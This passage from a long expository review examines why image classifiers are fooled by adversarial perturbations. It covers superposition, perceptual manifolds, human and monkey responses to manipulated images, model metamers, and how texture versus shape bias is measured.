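The product fᵢ · fₜ is the overlap between two directions, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. If an ordinary photograph activates two of them by 0.2, they add 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the target, and the network can learn to ignore such a small amount. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0. The target now looks strongly present, although the image contains nothing that normally activates it.

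*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. In its small artificial networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this further in networks that compressed 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When each feature was active less often, the networks represented more features per dimension and generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped at the point where they arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension, so in these toy models superposition affected robustness and robustness affected superposition.

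For a realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that had been adversarially trained at different strengths on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Nobody can count the true features in such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary network, a strong attack raised the number of active features from 126 to 351, but a simpler one raised it only to 128.

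This evidence is indirect, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its vulnerability changed. A robust network might be easier to rebuild because its activity is simpler in some other way, though they say they have no hypothesis for what that could be.

Adversarial training may reduce superposition by making networks give up fragile features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. The design almost guarantees this result. Strong features were 30 times as large as weak ones, and the attacker's total budget was a tenth of the average size of an input. That made the budget several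 times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attack could easily overwhelm one. The task was also to reconstruct numbers, with no labels to predict, so none of the 70 was "useful" in the sense that matters for classifying images.

Other results complicate the link between robustness and superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can as much as double the number of features a network uses in two-class tasks, and can cut it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in deep layers rose up to fourfold. The researchers think the direction of the change depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. This may fit what Gorton and Lewis found on the much harder ImageNet task, but both teams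 relied on sparse autoencoders, which can miscount features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report the clearest causal result in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them check whether a perturbation had changed the true answer as well as the network's. When the network had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and they closely followed the direction predicted by the overlaps between features. Attacks also carried over to other networks 98% of the time when the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, and only 5% of the time when it didn't.

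Superposition is the explanation most favorable to shared concepts. The network could have sensible features for ears and whiskers, and the perturbation would make them respond when they shouldn't, much as a bee sets off a frog's fly detector. Superposition less easily explains why a new network could learn about real cats from perturbed pictures of birds. If features overlapped at random, the perturbations should have taught the new network nothing, just as the ones Nakkiran built to exploit a single network's quirks taught nothing. Gorton and Lewis propose that perturbations carry mixtures of useful features, but they didn't test this. Stevinson and colleagues found that image networks trained from different starting points arrange their classes similarly, with "cat" close to "dog". If the overlaps follow real resemblances like this one, they could carry some information about cats.

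### Categories that contain almost everything

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a category's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to that category. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the manifold for "cat", for example, contains every possible image to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

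To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples spread in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, the measure, called the participation ratio, is:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others score 10. For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy, each category scored about 3,060 out of 3,072. Natural photographs of a category scored about 10, or about 20 by a measure based on the distances between neighboring samples. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) had earlier found, by a different method, that the categories of CIFAR-10 networks fill nearly all 3,072 dimensions.

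Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because the set of images that a network calls a cat extends in nearly every direction. Such a set comes close to nearly every point, so a photograph of a dog is never far from an image in it. In a simplified model with smooth, rounded sets, the average squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set went from few dimensions to all of them.

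They found the same pattern in CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed list of categories, so they defined each caption's set as every image whose similarity to the caption was at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the set's measured dimension was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The set for the nonsense caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" was just as large, and the samples for both kinds of caption looked like noise.

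Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional categories, and the search had to move further from random noise to reach them. The most robust still averaged about 250 dimensions. Some samples looked like the right animal, but only in the lowest-dimensional categories of the most robust networks. One network's "deer" category, with 80 dimensions, yielded a recognizable deer. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such networks can't merely be ignoring certain fragile features. This seems right, since a network that ignored a pattern would accept images with any amount of it, and its category wouldn't shrink.

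This explanation supports the idea that networks hold alien concepts more than the others do. These networks classify noise that looks random to people as a cat, with more than 90% confidence.

### Are photographs a fair measure of a human concept?

The comparison is between everything a network would accept and a sample of what people happen to have photographed. People would also accept drawings of cats, cats in false colors and cats seen through static. Strictly speaking, the human category has 3,072 dimensions too, because people would still see a cat if each color value in a clear photograph of one changed by a tiny amount, independently of the others.

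The participation ratio is less sensitive to this, because it gives little weight to directions in which the samples barely vary. Suppose someone adds random noise to the cat photographs until the noise contributes as much total variance as the photographs. People would probably still recognize many of the cats, and the ratio would rise from 10 to only about 40. Allowing for noisy pictures therefore doesn't come close to removing the gap.

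The starting point of the search matters more. Random noise already varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small change is enough for a network to classify the noise as a cat, the samples keep nearly all of that variation. Had the search started from photographs of trucks, small changes would have produced "cats" that varied about as much as truck photographs do, with a ratio close to 11. The figure of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects how little the search had to change the noise. This also makes the trend across the 18 networks less surprising, because a robust network by definition requires larger changes. Salvatore and colleagues did repeat the search from photographs for one category, but they did so to compare distances, which closely tracked the distances from noise.

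The cutoffs also exclude typical examples. Ordinary photographs reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a matching caption in CLIP, so a normal picture of a cat isn't in CLIP's "cat" set. Robust networks usually give correctly classified photographs a probability of 60% to 70%, well below the cutoff of 0.9. In both cases, the experiment measures images that score higher than real examples do.

The gibberish caption makes it even harder to equate the size of the set with the size of a concept. CLIP presumably has no concept of "kjdbfkw", yet the set for it is as large as the one for bedrooms. The measurement seems to capture how easily an attacker can steer CLIP toward any output. The measurement also counts everything the network accepts as a correct application of its category, which rules out that the network could be making mistakes.

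A fairer comparison would treat people and networks alike. Perception researchers do this with *metamers*. *MAME*, a paper on finding metamers with human feedback, defines them as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. If a network treats two images as the same, experimenters can test whether people do too. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports that people and networks disregard different changes. This supports a real difference in perception without requiring anyone to count the dimensions of the human concept "cat".

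### Telling the explanations apart

The claim about real regularities concerns photographs, and the claim about superposition concerns how a network stores what it learns from them. Both can be true, and Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as an addition to explanations based on data. Either could produce an oversized category. The sharper disagreements are over whether a particular pattern comes from the animal or from the method, and whether a feature is fragile in itself or because of how the network stores it.

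To test whether the imperceptible features are artifacts, experimenters could photograph the same cats with several cameras and train networks on each set of photos by several methods. A pattern that belongs to the fur should remain when the camera changes but be altered when someone clips the fur. A camera artifact should remain after the clipping but be altered when the camera changes, and a pattern created by the learning method should disappear when the method changes.

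To test the superposition explanation, someone could repeat the experiment with birds labeled "cat", this time with perturbations designed against a network whose features don't overlap. If a second network still learned to recognize real cats from them, the information must have come from regularities in the photographs. If small perturbations stopped working altogether, crosstalk would be the better explanation.

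Nobody yet has a reliable way to remove superposition throughout a realistic image network, but Stevinson and colleagues varied it in the final layer. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose final layer had between two and ten dimensions to represent the ten classes. With two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten, the correlation was only 0.16, yet small perturbations still fooled the network. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore can't be the whole cause of this vulnerability, although features in earlier layers may still interfere with each other.

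## Whether people respond to the same manipulated images

Experiments have found that images manipulated to fool neural networks also sway people, though usually much less. The size of the effect on people depends heavily on which network was used to design the manipulation. Researchers at first mostly took it for granted that these images don't fool people, and this apparent difference is partly why adversarial examples suggest that networks' concepts are alien to ours.

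One way to compare perturbations across experiments is to calculate how far each would move every color value if it were spread evenly over the picture, as a percentage of that value's full range. For the panda labeled "gibbon", the figure is under 0.4%. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a standard image file can't store a change that small.

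### Glimpses and guesses

Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations of up to 12.5%, which people can see but which don't normally change what they think the picture shows. They designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, and added a layer to each network that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. In the experiment, 38 people saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

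A perturbation could cause mistakes just by making the image harder to recognize, so some trials used the same perturbation upside down. The upside-down perturbation had almost no effect on networks, and people made fewer mistakes with it than with the upright one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment with the same design and number of people.

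In other trials, neither answer was correct. For example, people might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for an image of an airplane that the researchers had perturbed toward "dog" by up to 15.7%. They chose the targeted label more often than chance, which a loss of image quality can't explain.

Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally aren't fooled. They suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which ordinary classifiers lack, may help people recover. If so, people who make these mistakes in a hurry still know what a dog is. But time may not remove the effect entirely. When 50 people sorted cats and dogs with no time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found an error rate of 13.5% with the perturbations and 8.9% with flipped versions of them, possibly because the perturbations covered useful parts of the picture.

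Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess what a network will answer. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, and none of the images were flashed briefly. Many were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. When people saw a pattern with the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also beat chance on most images when the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a round golden blob that the network labeled "bagel".

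When people chose from all 48 labels in answer to "What is this?", 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. But chance was only about 2%, so someone could beat chance and still disagree with the network about most of the images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and varied greatly across people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. Once they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

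Even strong agreement between people and a network wouldn't show that people had made the network's mistake. Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda, but they think this may be due to the limits of human eyesight. If people can't see the pattern, their failure to find a gibbon doesn't show that they judge the pattern irrelevant to being a panda.

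### Small changes with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations closer in size to those that fool networks, from 0.8% to 6.3%. People could look at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they wanted. In one experiment with 389 people, for example, one version of an omelet photograph was perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants picked the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and the one that looked more like a truck in others.

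People's choices changed with the question they were asked, in the direction the networks predicted. A simple preference for the sharper or less distorted version can't explain this, because people would then have chosen the same version whichever question they were asked. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the predicted version about 6 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest perturbations they chose it 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect. A network that was not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

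In a separate task, participants made few errors in naming single perturbed pictures, even when the perturbation was largest. The perturbation gave them a little evidence for "cat", which the rest of the picture easily outweighed, but the same perturbation was enough to make the network answer "cat".

This result bears on whether imperceptible features are artifacts of how networks learn, because a quirk of training shouldn't push people toward the same label. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. However, they designed the perturbations to fool several networks, which probably excludes quirks specific to one network. Some perturbations may also contain slight but ordinary visual cues. People tended to prefer perturbations with stronger edges, so the result doesn't show that people use every pattern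 a network can use.

### Larger shifts from robust networks

Perturbations designed by robust, adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those designed by ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people animal pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. The largest perturbations in the main comparison were about 7.7%. When a robust network designed them, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

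The effects hardly changed when viewing times ranged from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain them. People still needed perturbations about twice as strong to make as many errors as a comparable robust network.

However, these people may have been correctly reporting what the altered images showed. Gaziv and colleagues call their perturbations small because people tolerate *random* changes of that size, and because two typical photographs are more than four times as far apart. But the same total change, concentrated in one part of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, could shift every color value in a 58-by-58-pixel patch by 30% of its range, and a patch that size has enough room for a drawing of a small animal. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that pasting in a target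 object can change people's answers with a somewhat smaller total change than this.

Gaziv and colleagues compared their method with blending in a photograph of the target animal, which had no effect when it changed the image by the same amount. So the network's changes were an unusually efficient way to make a dog look like a cat. Someone who answers "cat" may be describing the altered picture correctly. If so, the experiment shows that a robust network's evidence for "cat" overlaps with ours, not that people share the networks' weakness. This overlap is more direct evidence against an alien concept than a shared weakness would be.

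### Sensitive neurons, steady animals

Guo and colleagues looked for similar sensitivity in the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps the animal recognize objects. They fitted a network to the recordings, used it to design a perturbation for each site, showed the monkey each perturbed picture for 100 milliseconds, and refitted the network with the results. They repeated this over six days.

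A site's sensitivity was calculated as how far a perturbation moved its response, divided by how much the response normally varied across unperturbed pictures. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust ones. Perturbations of about 0.6% could make a site respond to pictures from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responded to its favorite. At 2.6%, responses averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favorite categories. The perturbed pictures usually didn't look like those favorite categories.

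These results don't show that the monkey mistook one thing for another. Guo and colleagues measured its neural activity while it kept its gaze steady, and didn't ask it to sort anything. The monkey's judgment also depends on many neurons, while each perturbation targeted one recording site. If the judgment rests on the average of 1,000 neurons and a perturbation moves one of them by three standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.003 of a single neuron's standard deviation. To change the judgment, a perturbation would have to push many neurons in the wrong direction at once.

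Neurons also respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) added similar randomness to artificial networks. Their responses to clean and perturbed inputs then overlapped, which made the networks harder to fool. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct errors across groups of neurons, but they leave open the possibility that monkeys' object recognition isn't robust.

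Larger changes to images do affect behavior. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used a model of face-selective neurons to alter pictures, for example by making a human face more monkeylike. Both people and monkeys responded as the model predicted, but the changes were clearly visible, at roughly 5.5% to 11%. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbations designed for chosen groups of neural sites in macaques, which had strong effects concentrated on those sites. This is closer to the coordinated change in neural activity that a mistaken judgment would require, but changing the activity of a group of neurons still isn't the same as changing what the animal takes the picture to show.

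### What a category ignores

Perturbations test what a category is sensitive to by finding small changes to a picture that produce a large change in the response. A network may also ignore differences that matter to people. To find these differences, Feather and colleagues built "model metamers", pictures that produce nearly the same activity as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network but may look nothing like it.

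A woman who sorts peaches by smell might call a hard peach ripe because of a trace of perfume, which would show that a faint scent can change her judgment. If she also put a peach-scented tennis ball with the ripe peaches, that would show that she ignores shape and weight. Teaching her to ignore the perfume wouldn't necessarily teach her to reject the tennis ball.

Feather and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's activity at a chosen stage matched its activity for a natural photograph. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted these images, called metamers, into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from the early stages of networks, which closely resembled the originals, but fell to near chance on metamers from the latest stages of standard networks. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise. The same thing happened with networks for recognizing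 speech and with networks that had learned without labels. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't make their metamers easier to recognize.

A late-stage metamer is hard to explain as a failure of performance. In a network without feedback, each stage receives only the previous stage's output. If a photograph of a cat and a patch of noise produce the same activity at some stage, every later stage will also respond identically to both, regardless of which answers the test allows. In practice the match is approximate, but the researchers required it to be far closer than the match between two random photographs.

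Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for people to recognize, though still much harder than natural photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't reliably produce more recognizable metamers.

Other networks also had trouble recognizing the metamers that people couldn't recognize. Each network seems to ignore its own set of differences between images, so the metamers aren't evidence that all networks share one concept of "cat" that people lack. People might have similar blind spots, but nobody can measure a brain's activity fully enough to build such an image for a particular person. Feather and colleagues doubt that the networks' blind spots are inevitable, because some changes to training and design reduced them.

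### Pictures that divide networks and people

A network can agree with people on images close to ordinary photographs and still disagree with them on other images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people judged 1,008 of these pictures with no time limit, choosing between the two networks' labels. A person's choice matched the majority answer of other participants 85% to 87% of the time, but the four networks used to make the pictures matched people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

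By design, the four networks had to average about 50%, because anyone who disagrees with one network in a pair must agree with the other. But one network could still have matched people about 86% of the time while the others fell below half, so it is informative that none stood out.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3%. The researchers explain that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for images close to natural photographs, and does not directly teach it where categories should end for images farther away. Their result can therefore be consistent with that of Gaziv and colleagues.

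The comparison still favors people, because the researchers chose pictures that divided networks. Researchers can also find pictures that divide people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that lay between two categories for networks, and collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people. More than half of the images drew noticeably mixed answers. The researchers then tuned networks to individual people, and these networks predicted each person's answers about 5 percentage points better than networks tuned to the group. With pairs of the individually tuned networks, they could generate digits that two particular people read differently.

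People also differ over where a category ends. But the images that were borderline for the networks before they were tuned on people's answers were mostly not borderline for people. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and how much people disagreed about it was only 0.08 before tuning and 0.74 afterward.

### Difference of degree, difference of kind

Small perturbations that fool several networks push people and networks toward the same label but affect networks far more strongly, so the difference looks mostly like one of degree. Adversarial training narrows the gap in sensitivity to about a factor of two in the one family of networks that Gaziv and colleagues tested. This is better explained by an oversensitive detector for a familiar category than by an alien concept.

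The metamers are stronger evidence of a difference in kind. People do no better than guessing on the worst of them, and the network has discarded the information it would need to tell them from real photographs. But other networks often can't recognize them either, so the difference is often specific to one network. The 14-point gap that Reznik and colleagues found across 17 networks is better evidence of something networks have in common, though it probably overstates the gap on ordinary pictures.

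## Measuring whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape

Most of the manipulations described so far are hard for people to see, but anyone can see texture, such as a cat's fur. When the texture and outline in an image suggest different objects, people go by the outline, while many image classifiers go by the texture. Researchers dispute how to measure this difference and how much of it is produced by the tests themselves.

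### How children come to rely on shape

Scientific American describes an early experiment by the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones. A researcher showed children a wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked which of several other toys were daxes. Some had the same shape but were larger, smaller, or made of cloth or sponge. Others had the same size and texture but a different shape. The children mostly chose toys with the same shape, as a figure published by Macmillan shows.

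Children seem to learn this preference. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) studied 17-month-olds, who are too young to consistently apply a name to other objects of the same shape. For seven weeks, eight of them played with pairs of objects that matched only in shape while an experimenter named the objects. When these children later heard a new name for an unfamiliar object, they applied it to the object with the same shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for untrained children, which is about chance. According to their parents' counts, the trained children also learned about 41 new object names during the study, compared with 14 for the untrained children.

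In a follow-up experiment, some children played with the same objects but never heard names for them, and others learned names for objects grouped by color or texture. Neither group developed a general preference for shape. Children apparently come to rely on shape because it is a good guide to the words they are learning. A network that learns its labels from other examples may come to rely on a different feature.

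### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by texture or by shape. CNNs slide small filters across an image and combine the results over larger and larger regions. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but this could have been because networks often fail on kinds of picture they weren't trained on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

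They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For animals, the texture pictures typically showed skin or fur, and for things like bottles, they showed many copies of the object side by side. All four networks in the main comparison had classified all of these pictures correctly. A style-transfer program then merged photographs with textures by adjusting an image until it matched the photograph's layout and the texture's overall statistics, both as measured inside a trained network. This produced 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

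Ten people saw each image for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a brief image of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with 50 layers, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. The researchers told ten more people to ignore shape and click on the texture, but these people still favored shape.

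Networks may favor texture because texture is nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a BagNet, a ResNet-50 modified to process only small patches of an image, so it can't relate distant parts. With patches 9 pixels wide, the correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, to make texture useless for recognising objects. The same BagNet design, trained and tested on these pictures, reached only 10.0% accuracy. When a ResNet-50 trained on them classified cue-conflict images by either shape or texture, it went by shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the standard version under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however,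 its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Because the same design had learned either preference, they concluded that the texture bias came from the training images.

### Cropping, blurring and the training task

Ordinary training procedures also contribute to texture bias. The training program usually alters a photograph at random before each use, which is called data augmentation. A standard alteration cuts out a random piece, sometimes as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarges it. A close-up of a cat's flank shows plenty of fur but very little of the cat's shape. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) replaced these random crops with central ones in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ResNet-50's percentage of shape choices rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, again counting only decisions that matched one of the two cues.

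They got a much larger effect by making the random crops bigger, adding random color changes, blur and noise, and training for longer. This raised the figure to 62.2% without any stylized pictures, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The training task mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels, reached 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels in the usual way. But SimCLR heavily blurs and recolors the training images. A network that Hermann and colleagues trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of the gain.

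Networks that favored texture in their answers still contained information about shape, but mostly did not use it. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes to read the shape category of cue-conflict images from a late layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. The probes were right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet, an older network whose answers also favored texture, probes identified shape more accurately than texture (77.9% to 65.6%). In both networks, probes identified shape less accurately in the stages closer to the output.

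### A score that ignores most failures

All these percentages are values of the same measure, shape bias. If S is the number of images a network classifies by shape and T the number it classifies by texture, then:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Shape bias is the percentage of shape choices among answers that match either the shape or the texture, so it excludes answers that match neither. A network that makes 80 shape choices and 20 texture choices in 100 trials has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that makes 8 shape choices, 2 texture choices and 90 choices that match neither, although it seldom recognises either cue.

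This happens to a lesser degree with real networks. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on labels chose the shape for 13.5% of all images and the texture for 48.2%. Another ResNet-50, trained to detect how far a photograph had been rotated, chose the shape for 14.2% and the texture for 29.8%. Its shape bias was higher, 32.3% against 21.9%, mainly because it recognized fewer textures. The gain in shape bias from blur, noise and larger crops came with a much larger rise in shape choices, from 11.7% of all images to 38.3%.

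The images may also exaggerate the difference between people and networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they can't identify the texture. The style-transfer program defines texture by statistics inside a network, which may not match what people recognize as fur or elephant skin.

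### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise further objections to the design. A "chair texture" made of many chairs also contains the outlines and colors of chairs. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network more of it to pick up. The icons people clicked on showed silhouettes, which could have nudged them toward shape.

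Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. The networks were unchanged, but their shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as training on stylized images raises it on the standard test.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much a network depends on each cue by removing cues one at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, then used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed color by converting the pictures to grayscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table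 gives the accuracy of people and networks as a share of their accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased toward texture. Better training reduces their dependence on local shape, and CLIP came closest to the human results.

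The two manipulations weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, at nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied on both cues equally could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. The standard ResNet-50 managed fairly well with less texture, but it lost a fifth of its accuracy where people lost about 2%, so it still depended on texture more than they did.

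The two experiments also measure different things. One tests whether a network can recognise objects without texture, and the other tests whether it goes by texture or shape when they conflict. A network can do well on the first and still go by texture in the second.

### Outlines and arrangement

"Shape" covers at least two things that these tests don't separate well. One is the outline of individual parts, such as a cat's ear or paw. Another is the overall arrangement of those parts, with the ears on top of the head and the head at one end of the body. A network could recognise cats by detecting ear and paw outlines anywhere in the picture, without any grasp of this global shape.

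The classic tests with children also don't show whether people recognise objects by how their parts fit together. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the usual toys have simple shapes that match exactly, so children can choose correctly without analysing how the parts are arranged.

To build a test in which only arrangement matters, Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that show one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a different arrangement. The generator gradually removes noise, and at each step the researchers combined its corrections for both arrangements. Because the two pictures consist of exactly the same pieces, the animals can't be told apart from the pieces alone.

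The test used 72 pairs of pictures from nine animal categories and counted a pair as correct only if a network recognized both pictures. Guessing would get about 1% of pairs right. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, while the best networks approached the human score. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so networks probably can't solve the test using small patterns along the seams between pieces.

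Training on stylized images raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Adversarial training gave a similar result. Across all 86 networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so either one accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

A low score doesn't always mean that a network ignores arrangement. ResNet-50 might just be bad at recognizing animals in black paint. If a network recognized 41% of these paintings, and its success on one picture in a pair were independent of its success on the other, it would get both right only about 17% of the time.

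Doshi and colleagues compared the networks' internal activity for different pictures. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activity than two wolves made from different pieces, all the way to the last layer. In a high-scoring network, the activity for the two wolves became more similar in the later layers. This supports the view that ResNet-50 represents the pieces more than the animal they form.

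### A separate score for each cue

Kim and colleagues tried to fix both the images and the formula with REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark of 6,000 images from 20 categories. The images show ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses, as white outlines on black, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, as rearranged patches from inside the object. People correctly identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, so both cues are much easier to recognize than in the cue-conflict images.

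A network chooses from its full list of labels, and the benchmark scores the position r of the right label in its ranking. For N images, the score is:

sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + ... + 1/r_N) / N

The right label contributes 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity this way for shape and texture separately. Their measure of shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, so it has the same weakness as the old formula, but they also report each sensitivity separately.

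When shape and texture were measured separately, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. On the cue-conflict images, however, 78% of its shape-or-texture choices followed texture, giving it a shape bias of 22%. One heavily adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74% on those images, which made it look much more human by the usual measure, but it was worse at recognizing outlines, with a shape sensitivity of only 0.43 compared with the ordinary network's 0.56.

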